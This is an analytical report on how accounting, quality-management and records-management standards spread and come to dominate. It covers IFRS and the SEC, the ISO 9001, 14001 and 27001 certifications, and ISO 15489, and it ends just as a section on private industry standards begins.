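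Listed Swiss companies can choose which accounting rules to follow, and national rules remain common among those worth less than 6 billion francs, according to slides from the IFRS Foundation (2026). Among companies worth between 4 and 6 billion francs, those using IFRS were followed by slightly more analysts on average than those using national rules (6.3 against 5.5). Below 4 billion there was little difference. This suggests that the international network is most useful to companies large enough to attract foreign investors. But the causation may run the other way, because companies that analysts already follow have more reason to choose IFRS.

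### Does the same text mean the same practice?

Countries that say they use IFRS do not always use the same rules. Ramanna and Sletten found that, during the years they studied, China made exceptions on group accounts, on valuing assets at current prices and on reversing earlier write-downs. Nepal wrote its own standards from the international ones, with different wording and some gaps. Thailand used the 2005 version, also with exceptions. Ramanna and Sletten classed all three as partial adopters, though a widely used Deloitte website listed Nepal as a full one.

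The IFRS Foundation began profiling national practice partly to test the claim that IFRS came in many local "flavours", according to Deloitte's *The global reach of IFRS is expanding*. In its 2018 analysis, the Foundation found that countries had made few changes to the text. The EU's departure from the international rules, for example, affected fewer than two dozen banks out of about 8,000 companies. Local changes to the wording therefore seem to be a small problem in most countries that require IFRS, though the Foundation has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

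Identically worded standards can still lead to different practices. Some IFRS allow a company to choose between methods, and Becker and colleagues report that these choices often follow systematic patterns. Accountants also carry over interpretations from their old national rules. Above all, auditors and regulators differ in how strictly they check compliance. According to Ramanna and Sletten, the World Bank named weak enforcement as a key challenge in nearly every emerging market that was moving towards IFRS.

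The small countries that respond most to network benefits also tend to have the weakest market institutions, so decoupling is most likely where the pressure to adopt is strongest. Some of those countries may also have given up national rules that suited their courts and auditors better.

Whether investors have gained from IFRS is harder to establish than its popularity suggests. In theory, comparable accounts make foreign companies cheaper to analyse, so more people buy their shares, the shares become easier to trade, and the companies can raise money at lower cost. The IFRS Foundation's slides claim several of these benefits for countries that adopt the standards, including more foreign analysts, more investment and cheaper capital.

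Becker and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the research as a whole supports positive effects on capital markets in the short run. Lasting effects are much harder to judge, because the financial crisis began only two years after the EU switched to IFRS. Many countries also introduced IFRS alongside other securities reforms, so researchers who compare markets before and after may attribute the effects of those reforms to the accounting rules. Researchers also often record adoption as a simple yes or no, which ignores how strictly the standards are enforced.

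Enforcement also appears to matter to foreign investors. Ramanna and Sletten cite research on American mutual funds in 14 countries that adopted IFRS, where the funds' share of ownership rose or fell depending on how credibly each country had put the standards into practice. The claim that IFRS attract foreign capital is therefore reasonably well supported for countries with credible enforcement, but doubtful for others.

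### Could the United States withdraw its acceptance?

Large foreign companies, including Shell and Rio Tinto, use IFRS in the annual reports they file with the SEC (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility*). Two developments since 2025 have made that arrangement less secure.

Only a "foreign private issuer" can file IFRS accounts without reconciling them to US GAAP, and in June 2025 the SEC asked for views on narrowing that category. *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the SEC's reasons. In 2003 the companies in this category that filed annual reports most often came from Canada and Britain. By 2023 the most common place of incorporation was the Cayman Islands and the most common headquarters was mainland China. Most now trade almost entirely in American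 markets, so the SEC doubts that any other regulator supervises them closely. One option is to require a listing on a major foreign exchange. A company that lost the status would have to prepare its accounts under US GAAP.

The other is a dispute about money. In Paris on 10 September 2025 Atkins, by then the SEC's chair, said the SEC might need to carry out "a retrospective review" of the 2007 decision, which he had supported, if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC may reconsider foreign companies’ use of global accounting standards in US* (2025). He also criticised the IFRS Foundation's newer sustainability board, which he thought could divert attention and money from accounting. The Foundation replied that it funds the two boards separately and that neither set of standards imposes requirements on the other. The Disclosure Hub commentary expressed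 doubt that funding was his real concern and attributed the speech to hostility towards sustainability reporting.

SEC officials sounded more cooperative at a conference that December but repeated the warning. Chief accountant Kurt Hohl wanted FASB and the IASB to work together and reduce their differences, and hoped the SEC could keep accepting IFRS. But he said most of the Foundation's funding went to sustainability standards. Nigel James, another SEC official, warned of a "serious risk of fragmentation" if nobody solved the funding problem.

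The Foundation's finances do have a weak point, whatever the SEC's motives. It lost £2 million in 2024. It reported a £1.3 million surplus for 2025, but this came partly from late payments for 2024 and postponed spending. It has reserves of £49 million, has cut staff costs by 15%, and is shrinking each board from 14 members to 10. Only about a quarter of the jurisdictions that use its accounting standards contribute money, according to *Outlook 2026* (Lugo, 2026).

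International accounting standards have a free-rider problem. A country can use the standards without helping to pay for them, and each new adopter adds to the benefits of the network without necessarily adding to the board's income. The Foundation therefore relies on voluntary contributions, some of them from large accounting firms, which also raises the worry that funders could influence the rules. FASB avoids much of this because federal law makes listed companies pay.

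So far the SEC has not acted on its threat. The reporting reforms it proposed in May 2026 largely leave out foreign companies until it finishes its wider review (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Cleary Discusses SEC's Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief*, 2026). In August the Foundation announced plans to strengthen both of its boards (Cohn, *IFRS Foundation plans overhaul*, 2026).

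If the SEC again required foreign companies listed in the United States to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP, those companies would face higher costs, and some might leave American exchanges. The laws that require IFRS elsewhere would not change. To abandon IFRS, each government would still have to write or borrow a replacement and retrain its accountants, and its companies' accounts would no longer be comparable with those of its trading partners. A shortage of money at the IASB could do more damage. If the board became too slow to deal with new kinds of transactions, countries might start amending IFRS for themselves, and the rules could diverge without any country formally leaving.

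## Why did ISO 9001 and the other ISO management standards spread so widely?

Accounting standards spread because governments required companies to use them. Few laws oblige an ordinary company to be certified to ISO 9001, ISO's standard for quality management, yet 1,611,729 ISO 9001 certificates were valid at the end of 2025, according to the *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) from Global ACI, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies. ISO 14001, for environmental management, came second with 739,390, and ISO 45001, for health and safety at work, had 599,532.

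To earn an ISO 9001 certificate in the 1990s, a firm wrote a manual describing how it reviewed contracts, controlled designs, bought materials and inspected its output (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, 2002). An outside auditor compared the manual with actual practice and issued a certificate, typically for three years, with regular audits during that time. The requirements don't depend on the product, so a steelworks and a hospital can use the same text.

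### From military contracts to an international standard

ISO 9001's requirements began as conditions for selling to the American military. The National Academies' *Appendix D Elements of ISO 9000* traces many of them to MIL-Q-9858, the US Department of Defense's quality programme. NATO adopted the programme's provisions in 1968, and Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted the NATO version in 1970. In 1979 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 5750, the first commercial standard of this kind.

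Big buyers in the space, nuclear and power industries had also begun to demand documented procedures. At first each customer audited its own suppliers, according to the University of Plymouth's *Quality Management Systems (ISO 9000)*, and customers' requirements differed widely, according to a University of Pittsburgh history. This was expensive. If 20 customers each audit the same 50 suppliers, they carry out 1,000 audits, but 50 are enough if all 20 customers accept the same certificate. The saving grows with the number of customers that accept the certificate, so it is a network benefit.

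ISO set up a committee on quality in 1979 and worked from the British text, according to *ISO 9001 Continues to Evolve*, by the German certifier DQS. In 1987 it published the result as ISO 9000, which the Pittsburgh history describes as almost identical to BS 5750. Britain already had about 6,000 BS 5750 certificates by then, so the international standard started with experienced auditors and a ready supply of users. ISO 9000 is a family of documents, and since a revision in 2000 ISO 9001 has been the only one in the family to which organisations can be certified.

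The table shows how widely the certificates have spread. The 2024 figures come from GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* and the earlier ones from Guler and colleagues. The survey's methods changed between those dates, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Country | September 1993 | December 1998 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 | 32,988 |
| United States | 2,059 | 24,987 | 28,783 |
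| Germany | 1,534 | 24,055 | 45,983 |
| Italy | 864 | 18,095 | 101,426 |
| India | 73 | 3,344 | 95,007 |
| China | 35 | 8,245 | 651,851 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 | 1,474,118 |

In 1993 British firms held 60% of the world's certificates. By 2024 they held about 2%, and China held 44%.

### How buyers passed the requirement down the supply chain

The EU did much to spread ISO 9000. While preparing its single market, due in 1992, it built the standard into its system for assessing products, and some directives required firms to have a registered quality system. The Pittsburgh history also mentions a perception that firms needed ISO 9000 to do business with Europe. Such a belief can spread a standard beyond the firms legally required to adopt it, much as buyers' expectations can make a product dominant in Katz and Shapiro's model.

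Governments also promoted ISO 9000 through their purchasing. Guler and colleagues report that many public agencies required certificates from their contractors, and that more than a hundred countries adopted ISO 9000 as their national standard for quality assurance. In the mid-1990s the US Department of Defense, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration decided to accept it from suppliers.

Large companies made similar demands. In a 1991 survey, more than half of the large firms in the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Spain and Switzerland required certified supplies. In Singapore, local suppliers had to get certificates because multinationals with factories there asked for them.

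A certified supplier has a reason to require certification from its own suppliers. The standard covers purchasing, so the firm must show that it controls the quality of what it buys, and a certificate from the seller is convenient evidence. The requirement can therefore reach firms that have never dealt with the government or multinational that first imposed it.

When a buyer asks for a certificate, the supplier pays for it directly, so a large customer could replace its own inspections with audits at its suppliers' expense. In 1996 certification cost a firm about $187,000 on average and took between nine months and more than two years. The supplier might raise its prices to recover the money, but a small firm competing for a big contract would find that difficult.

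Certifiers also have good reason to market the standards, because they compete for clients and earn fees for auditing against each one. IAF (2025), the accreditation association that Global ACI has since replaced, counted 7,513 accredited certifiers of management systems at the end of 2024. For most of their history, the non-profit standard-setters in forestry or accounting have had no comparable group of firms selling their standards.

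### What the statistical studies found

Guler and colleagues tested the importance of these pressures with data on 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They examined whether a country's circumstances in one year predicted its number of certificates the next. These circumstances included government consumption, as a sign of how much the state buys, and the presence of foreign multinationals. They also included the number of certificates in the countries it traded with most, and in countries that traded in the same kinds of products.

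All of these predicted more certificates. The last result points to competition. Suppose two countries both export car parts but sell them to different customers. Neither is under pressure from the other's buyers, but firms in one may still seek certificates after seeing firms in the other do so, because they learn from their example or fear losing export orders.

The study can't fully separate the reasons for adoption. Government consumption includes much spending that has nothing to do with contractors. A link between trading partners might come from customers' demands, shared professional norms or imitation. Guler and colleagues accept that these are hard to tell apart in practice.

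Later studies support the role of trade. *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, which covers 130 countries from 1995 to 2001, finds that exports to the EU, the local presence of multinationals and colonial ties to Europe helped to spread ISO 9000. Trade with the EU also helped to spread IFRS, where it accounted for most of the measured network effect.

Corbett's *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries, because country totals can't show whether the firms that adopted the standard were the ones under pressure from foreign buyers. It tested four conditions that would all have to hold if supply chains had spread the standard. The results were consistent with the standard having spread partly upstream, from customers to their foreign suppliers. Firms that export to a country may therefore also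 adopt its management practices.

In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) found a similar pattern for ISO 14001 across 108 countries over seven years. Trade encouraged firms to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets had already adopted it. Governments and corporations can also hold a standard back, as Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) note in their study of ISO 14001.

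These studies explain how ISO 9000 spread better than they explain why it had no serious rival. That was probably partly because the organisations most able to create a rival used ISO's text instead. Most national standards bodies adopted ISO 9000 as their own. Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and the three big American carmakers certified their suppliers themselves, but with criteria based on ISO 9000. Industries with special needs got their own versions, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices. In the switching model's terms, these adaptations reduced the fit gap that might otherwise have sustained a competitor.

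### One structure for many standards

Since 2012 ISO has written its management system standards with the same main clauses in the same order: the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Much of the wording is also identical.

In February 2024, for example, ISO (2024) published one amendment template with "XXX management system" as a placeholder for the standard's name. It added a sentence to clause 4.1 requiring the organisation to decide "whether climate change is a relevant issue", and a related note to clause 4.2. ISO then added the same words to its standards for quality, the environment, information security and other subjects.

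A firm with several certificates can therefore run one system for internal audits, staff training, document control and management reviews. An auditor can check those shared parts once and spend the rest of the audit on what is specific to each standard, such as emissions for ISO 14001 or access to data for ISO/IEC 27001. The Swiss certifier SQS reports that customers expand their contracts because integrated systems are simpler to run. At the end of 2025, 17% of its customers held three or more of its certificates.

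ISO's management standards share a layout, which gives ISO an advantage when it enters a new subject. A firm that already holds ISO 9001 can add another ISO standard more cheaply than a rival standard with a different layout. Certificates for ISO 45001, published in 2018, rose by 392% in 2020, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021), although many of the firms were moving from OHSAS 18001, the older standard it replaced. ISO 30301 for records and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management use the same layout.

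The common structure can't explain the success of ISO 9001 itself. Quality Digest's *ISO 9001 Certifications Top 1M Mark* (2010) reported that the standard had already passed a million certificates in the 2009 survey.

### How many certificates are there?

The standard source for the number of certificates is the ISO Survey, which the oil company Mobil began in 1990 and ISO took over in 1996. ISO doesn't issue certificates, so it must ask certifiers for their numbers. Many certifiers regard their client lists as a trade secret, according to Harmes-Liedtke (2020) in *QI Data*, and ISO doesn't publish which ones take part. ISO warned in its notes to the 2020 survey that totals for some countries fluctuated because certifiers had dropped out.

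In 2018 ISO also changed its survey questions, because some certifiers had been confusing certificates with sites. One certificate can cover many factories or offices. The recorded number of ISO 14001 certificates fell that year from 362,610 to 307,059, and Germany's environment agency considers the figures from before and after the change not comparable.

The sharpest recent change also comes largely from differences in reporting. ISO 9001 certificates appeared to fall by a third in 2023 and then rise by 76% in 2024. China's accreditation body did not take part in the 2023 survey, according to the Umweltbundesamt's *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025), but was included in the 2024 figures. The table combines ISO's totals for 2022 with GlobalSTD's figures for the later years.

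| Standard | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | China in 2024 | Rest of the world in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | 1,265,216 | 837,978 | 1,474,118 | 651,851 | 822,267 |
| ISO 14001 | 528,903 | 300,410 | 676,232 | 381,019 | 295,213 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 71,549 | 47,291 | 96,709 | 33,359 | 63,350 |

ISO 9001 gained 636,140 certificates in 2024, but without China's 651,851, the total would have been slightly lower than in 2023. The same is true of ISO 14001. The comparison is approximate because the 2023 totals may include some certificates in China from certifiers accredited abroad.

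Comparing 2022 with 2024 is more useful because China took part in both years. The number of ISO 9001 certificates grew by about 17% between them. China had about 552,000 of the 2022 certificates, according to Statista's *Countries with the highest number of valid ISO 9001 certificates worldwide* (2024), so it supplied roughly half of the growth.

Better reporting may also explain some of the rest. The British accreditation body UKAS (2024) reminded certifiers that they had to upload their certificates to a central database, IAF CertSearch, by 26 October 2024. Its German counterpart, DAkkS, doesn't enforce the rule and has warned that uploading may break accreditation law (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). ISO/IEC 27001 seems to have grown more strongly than the other two, since its total outside China was a third higher than its 2023 count with China included.

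The 2025 survey shows a rise of about 9% for both ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. It counts more than 3.28 million certificates in total and includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time.

Growth has been uneven, though. The United States had about 45,000 ISO 9001 certificates in 2006, according to Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, and 28,783 in 2024. Kline suggests the number fell because American manufacturers moved production abroad. If so, some certificates may have moved with the factories, and the fall is not evidence that a rival standard is winning.

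ISO 9001's users have kept to one standard through a slow revision. Kline recounts that member countries voted four times against any major change before a majority agreed. ISO published the new edition in September 2026, 11 years after the previous one (Wright (2026), *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard*). China is revising its national version to match, according to *新版质量管理体系国际标准正式发布* (2026) from the business news outlet 第一财经. If China had kept the old text or written a different one, it would have split the field, because it has more certificates than the next nine countries combined.

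### The stricter European scheme that lost to ISO 14001

ISO 14001 did face a direct rival, the EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), which opened to companies in 1995, a year before ISO published its standard. EMAS is more demanding. A registered organisation must publish a statement of its environmental performance, have an independent verifier check it, and show that it complies with environmental law. ISO 14001 requires a commitment to meet legal obligations and a system for doing so, but no public report.

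EMAS started earlier than ISO 14001 and had a powerful sponsor, but it has only about 4,000 registered organisations. ISO 14001 had 22,847 certificates by 2000, according to the Umweltbundesamt, and Italy alone had 28,116 in 2024. An early start evidently does little for a standard if customers don't ask for it.

Many companies probably chose ISO 14001 over EMAS because it took less work and required them to disclose less to the public. But ISO 14001 also had a wider reach. EMAS began as a European scheme, so a buyer in Japan or Brazil had little reason to ask for it, whereas ISO 14001 had the support of ISO's members worldwide and a network of auditors who already visited the same firms for ISO 9001. It is unclear from this case how much each advantage mattered.

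The EU responded to ISO 14001's success by incorporating the standard's management system requirements into EMAS in 2001. A company certified to ISO 14001 can therefore register with EMAS by completing the extra steps. EMAS is now a stricter option used by only a small group of companies, many of them in countries whose authorities reward registration.

### Information security, where the ISO text did not win everywhere

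ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security. The number of certificates grew from 9,246 at the end of 2008 (ISO, 2009) to 33,290 in 2016 (ISO, 2017). China is now the standard's largest user. China's first project under ISO's research grants, a study of how it affects digital trade, came out in October 2026, according to 每经网's *我国牵头的信息安全标准与数字贸易ISO研究基金项目成果发布* (2026).

American software companies often offer their customers a SOC 2 report instead. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria for these reports, and an independent accounting firm examines the company's controls against them. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on the design of the controls as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months.

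An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report both reassure customers that a supplier protects their data. The certificate confirms that the supplier has a working system for managing security risks. The SOC 2 report describes individual controls, and a Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and any failures, which is detail some customers want.

SOC 2's lead in the United States is hard to measure because companies usually share the reports only in confidence, so there is no register to count. The United States had 4,260 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2024, the fifth-highest number in the world. That looks low for the home of the largest software companies, but it isn't good evidence, by itself, that SOC 2 kept the ISO standard out. The United States has 4.4% of the world's ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and only 2% of those for ISO 9001, which has no rival like SOC 2.

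Unlike EMAS, SOC 2 came from a profession that large American companies already paid to audit their accounts, and it had a domestic market big enough to sustain it. US accounting rules are in a similar position, although no law protects SOC 2 the way the SEC protects FASB. A software company selling on both sides of the Atlantic can also get both documents, and the second costs less than the first because much of the evidence is the same. Both standards can therefore survive, as the switching model predicts when adopting both is cheap.

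### Does a certificate change how a firm works?

Firms that seek a certificate to keep a customer are tempted to decouple, by writing the manual without changing how they work. The auditor is supposed to catch them, but the firm chooses and pays the auditor. Kline reports concerns that the quality of ISO 9001 audits has fallen and that auditors' pay has stagnated for years, which might lead some to cut corners. These concerns come mostly from critics within the industry, who don't measure how common poor audits are. Fake certificates are a separate problem. IAF (2024) hoped that its public database would make them too difficult to use by 2025.

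Early research on the benefits was mixed. Guler and colleagues cite one study that reported better information gathering, staff development and supplier relations, and others that found no improvement in customer satisfaction, operational performance or foreign sales. Guler and colleagues took the high costs and doubtful benefits as a sign that something besides efficiency was driving adoption.

Standards users give more practical reasons. In a 2025 survey with 861 responses, they named quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards, while regulation and suppliers' requirements justified much of the daily use, according to CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*. The survey covers standards of all kinds, and users may be reluctant to admit using them only for show.

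Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) provides the best evidence of real gains. They studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

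Matching companies in this way removes observable differences such as industry and size, but well-run companies may still be more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive. Even if the certificate caused the growth, it might have done so by giving firms access to customers who buy only from certified suppliers, so a firm could profit without improving what it makes. The fall in injuries is more direct evidence of a change in daily work, but it was small.

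## How far does one standard dominate records management?

ISO 15489 is the best-known standard in records management and the leading one for concepts and principles, but it has no comparable position in binding requirements or software specifications. It is based on a standard that Australian records managers wrote because ISO 9000 called for "quality records" without explaining what made a record good. ISO 9001 auditors need proof that a firm does what its manual describes, and most of that proof consists of records, such as contracts and inspection results. Many firms failed their early audits because they kept poor records, according to Pember's *Sorting Out the Standards*, a guide for the profession.

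### What makes a record good evidence?

Records managers decide which records an organisation needs, make sure that staff create and store them, and later arrange for them to be destroyed or transferred to an archive. ISO (2016) defines a record as information that an organisation or person keeps as evidence and as an asset, to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. The format doesn't matter, so both a signed letter and a database entry can be records.

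Suppose a manager approves a payment by email, and an auditor asks about it five years later. ISO lists four qualities that make the email authoritative evidence. It is authentic if the manager really sent it at the time shown. It is reliable if it gives a full and accurate account of what the manager approved. It has integrity if it is complete and nobody has altered it without authority. It is usable if staff can still find, open and interpret it. The email also needs metadata that describes its context and handling, such as who sent it and which contract it concerned.

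Auditors, judges and citizens may later ask about a payment that they did not see a manager approve. Shared principles help these outsiders decide how far to trust a record, and help organisations exchange records.

### From six Australian parts to one international text

In 1996 Standards Australia published the six-part AS 4390, the first national standard devoted to records management. ISO's members then voted on whether to issue the Australian text unchanged, but too many had reservations for it to pass. In 1997 specialists from Australia, Britain, France, Sweden and the United States asked ISO to set up a subcommittee to rework it. The result, ISO 15489, appeared in October 2001 as a general standard and a separate report of guidelines.

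According to steffclarke's blog post *ISO Standards for Archives and Records Management*, the drafters left out some elements that were accepted practice in Australia and New Zealand but not elsewhere, in order to win agreement. One difficult word was "appraisal". In many countries it means choosing which records to keep permanently as archives. Australians also use it for the earlier work of analysing a business to decide which records it should create. In *Standard ISO 15489*, Dan, an official at the National Archives of Australia, pointed out that the 2001 text never used the word, although the idea appeared throughout.

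The terminology was also a compromise. When Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1—2002* (2002) brought the international text back to Australia, it replaced several terms with Australian ones, such as "disposal" for "disposition" and "recordkeeping system" for "records system".

Records managers also disagree about theory. In the lifecycle model, a record passes through stages, from creation through office use to destruction or the archive. In the continuum model, influential in Australia, keeping records is one continuous activity that serves many users and purposes at once. *International records management standards* (Oliver, 2014) suggests that trust among the original drafters may have helped them agree, and that their success masked lasting fundamental differences.

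The group behind ISO 15489 was small and mostly from the public sector, compared with the buyers and certifiers that spread ISO 9001. Australia's committee included archivists, records managers, internal auditors, a university and several government bodies. The council of Australia's government archives (now CAARA) endorsed ISO 15489 as best practice on 8 March 2002, five days before Standards Australia published its version (CAARA 2002).

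The federal and New South Wales archives also turned the principles into instructions by writing a manual, known as DIRKS, for designing recordkeeping systems. The federal archives worked with up to 75 agencies on parts of it over 18 months, but Dan reported that agencies still interpreted the standard in different ways.

### Why the 2016 edition contains fewer instructions

The next edition took much longer than earlier drafters had hoped. Several attempts at a revision had collapsed before a new working group met in Berlin in May 2012. In *Crunch time* (Findlay, 2018), the group's project lead wrote that some members wanted a "low impact" revision that would cause little disruption at home, while others wanted to remove habits left over from paper files.

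Appraisal was one of the most contentious subjects, and this time the broader Australasian meaning prevailed. IDM's *Navigating the shoals of ISO standards* told Australian readers that little in the new edition would be new to them. Other countries needed more explanation, and ISO set up another working group to describe how to do appraisal.

To keep the standard flexible, the drafters dropped the method for designing a records system and left that choice to each country or industry. They also left out requirements that an auditor could check, because they wanted local and industry bodies to write any tests of compliance. ISO later withdrew the guidelines that had accompanied the first edition, according to steffclarke, so the standard is now a single text of about 20 pages. ISO has since confirmed it without revising it again.

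In the switching model, these choices reduced the fit gap. A country can adopt general principles without giving up its own methods, so it has little reason to write a rival standard. But general principles also require less of the organisations that adopt them. One British organisation that did not use the first edition believed most of its work already complied and saw no benefit in checking.

### Is ARMA's set of principles a rival?

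ARMA International, a US-based professional association, publishes the Generally Accepted Recordkeeping Principles. The name imitates US GAAP, the American accounting rules, but ARMA has no regulator like the SEC backing it.

ARMA's eight principles cover much of the same ground as the five in ISO 15489:

| Subject | ISO 15489 (2016) | ARMA's Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the organisation | Managing records is an integral part of doing business | No separate principle |
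| Quality of evidence | Records should be authentic, reliable, complete and usable | Integrity; Availability |
| Context | A record consists of content and metadata | No separate principle |
| What to keep, and for how long | Decisions follow an analysis of the business, its risks, and its legal and social setting | Compliance; Retention; Disposition |
| Running the system | Systems apply controls and depend on policies, assigned duties, monitoring and training | Accountability; Transparency; Protection |

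ARMA's list describes what a good programme achieves, in words that a manager outside the profession can follow. ISO 15489 focuses more on what a record is and how to decide which records to create. An organisation can use both without contradiction, for example by presenting ARMA's list to its board and using ISO's concepts to design its systems.

ARMA also takes part in the ISO subcommittee, and *The value of international standards for records management*, by Oliver and Foscarini, groups ARMA's principles with documents that draw on the ISO standards or show their influence. ARMA's list is therefore better described as a companion to ISO 15489 than as a serious rival. It is unclear how many organisations use the list, so it may still be more familiar than ISO 15489 in the United States.

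### Several specifications for software

A software buyer needs more detailed requirements than ISO 15489 contains. A specification might state that a program must stop users from deleting a record before its retention period ends. Governments began writing such specifications before an international standard existed.

The US Defense Department issued its records management standard, DoD 5015.2, in November 1997, and the National Archives endorsed it for federal use a year later, according to metaarchivist's *When Records Management Stopped Patenting the Future*. One of the department's test centres checked commercial products against it. In Europe, a forum of archives and other specialists proposed a counterpart, MoReq, which the European Commission funded in 2000. Britain's Public Record Office wrote its own requirements, and the Australian state of Victoria developed a separate framework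 for archiving electronic records. *National Standards*, a reading list from ARANZ, New Zealand's archives and records association, includes all four.

These documents can compete for the same organisation. Tough's *Records Management Standards and the Good Governance Agenda in Commonwealth Africa* describes two American-funded projects in Uganda that recommended a records program for government registries on the basis that DoD 5015.2 would be introduced with it, although Uganda had not adopted that specification for its public service as a whole. Tough compared the result to the mixed fleets of Land Rovers, Toyotas and Jeeps that donors leave behind, each needing its own spare parts and trained mechanics. Staff who moved between ministries could face incompatible systems. South Africa was considering whether to adapt the American specification, the British one, or both.

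ISO 16175 is the most obvious candidate for a common specification. It began as three modules that the International Council on Archives published in 2008, and it covers ordinary business software as well as dedicated records programs. The National Archives of Australia lists it among the standards for federal agencies. There is no count of the products that meet ISO 16175 or the governments that require it, so its lead over other specifications is unproven.

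### The certifiable standard that few organisations seem to use

In 2011 ISO published ISO 30301, a management system standard for records. It requires an organisation to set a records policy and objectives, and to measure its performance against them. ISO 15489 supplies the underlying principles, and ISO 30301 adds requirements that an auditor can check. The current edition (ISO, 2019) lets an organisation declare its own conformity, ask an outside party to confirm the declaration, or seek certification.

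There appears to be no published worldwide total of ISO 30301 certificates. The ISO Survey omitted the standard both in 2020, when it covered 12 standards according to IAF's list, and in 2024, when it covered 16 according to GlobalSTD. Low numbers alone don't explain the omission, because the 2024 survey included an oil and gas standard with just 26 certificates.

The available evidence suggests that take-up of ISO 30301 is low. South Korea made it a national standard in 2013, but few of the country's institutions are known to have been certified. Japan adopted the text only in 2023 (JSA, *JIS X 30301:2023*, 2023).

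Professionals had seemed to want a standard with auditable requirements. McLeod's *ISO 15489*, an early report on a British study of 50 organisations, found that 72% of those using ISO 15489 and 81% of those not using it thought it a disadvantage that it was not a compliance standard. One participant wanted it to carry more legal or regulatory weight. ISO 30301 provided auditable requirements, but ISO could not supply the legal force or customer demand that would make a certificate worth paying for. ISO 9001 audits already cover some of a firm's records, which probably reduces demand further.

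Public bodies often have binding rules from another source. Archives New Zealand issued a mandatory standard for information and records management in 2016 under the country's Public Records Act, and the National Archives of Australia has its own standard for federal agencies. These national rules don't compete with one another, because each applies to different organisations, but they reduce the need for ISO 30301. ISO 30301 may have no certifiable international rival, but that doesn't make it dominant without evidence that it is widely used.

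### How many organisations actually follow ISO 15489?

According to Findlay, more than 50 countries had formally adopted the first edition of ISO 15489, and it had been translated into 15 languages. The figures are good evidence of international acceptance, but they come from the leader of the revision. They also describe decisions by national standards bodies, and an organisation in an adopting country may never have read the standard.

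ISO 15489's influence on public rules is clearest in Australia and New Zealand. Pember reports that Australia's newer recordkeeping laws drew heavily on AS 4390 and then on ISO 15489. She calls voluntary standards that gain force in this way "quasi-mandatory". Oliver and Foscarini list Archives New Zealand's standards among the documents that ISO's work influenced. But the National Archives of Australia now names three standards for federal agencies (its own, a metadata standard and ISO 16175), and ISO 15489 is not among them. The standard's ideas can persist without a citation, which makes its present influence harder to measure.

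McLeod's British study of organisations found that 29 of its 50 participants were using ISO 15489. That 58% can't be read as a national adoption rate, because the researchers recruited through a professional mailing list and their own contacts. Most of the central government participants were not using the standard, often because they were busy preparing for freedom of information law, which had its own official code on records.

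Among users of the standard, 79% had a records policy and 96% had written procedures, compared with 76% and 85% of non-users. The gaps are small, and better-organised bodies may have been more likely to choose the standard, so this is weak evidence that adopting it changed much.

The later results were no more encouraging. According to Oliver and Foscarini's summary, two years of data from more than 50 organisations showed that the impact "had not been huge". The standard had influenced records professionals but few people outside the profession. *Consulting records management oracles*, by McLeod and Childs, describes the project's final phase, in which the researchers consulted a panel of experts. One conclusion was that ISO 15489 was in danger of disappearing unless somebody promoted it, for instance through education.

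In Commonwealth Africa, ISO 15489 spread through professional contacts. Tough wrote to the heads of 17 national archives and received ten replies. Seven had heard of the standard, many of them at a regional archives conference, and six of the seven planned to use it. Two were rewriting their manuals and intended to cite ISO 15489 to give the manuals more authority. But seven of the eight archives that already had manuals knew of government bodies that ignored them, so a better manual might not change practice.

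Education provides the strongest evidence of dominance. In 2014 Oliver and Foscarini surveyed 172 educators and trainers worldwide. Of the 81 who taught postgraduates, only two made no use of the main part of ISO 15489, and 48 rated it very or extremely important in designing their courses. Teachers used the newer ISO 30300 series less. Touch typing courses helped QWERTY in a similar way, but the comparison is limited because a records manager can learn ISO's concepts and still work under local rules.

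The survey is also biased towards people who care about standards, because the researchers recruited mainly through professional mailing lists. They knew of no other large study of the standards' impact since the British project. The largest gap in the evidence concerns private companies. AS 4390 had less visible influence on them than on Australian governments, and nobody appears to have measured how many now use ISO 15489.

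## Why did electronics and chemicals get one private standard, and forestry and clothing several?

The drafters of ISO 15489 kept records managers together partly by leaving out requirements that some of them would have rejected. Companies faced a similar choice when campaigners began to criticise logging, sweatshops and chemical accidents. In electronics and chemicals, the leading firms agreed on one undemanding private standard. In forestry and clothing, the early standards required more and gave campaigners some control, and companies that disliked this created their own.

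This explanation comes from Fransen and Conzelmann, who compared the four industries. They interviewed people from standard-setters, companies and campaign groups in chemicals, electronics and clothing between 2005 and 2011, and read documents published between 1996 and 2013. For forestry they relied on other scholars' work.

### Eight possible causes

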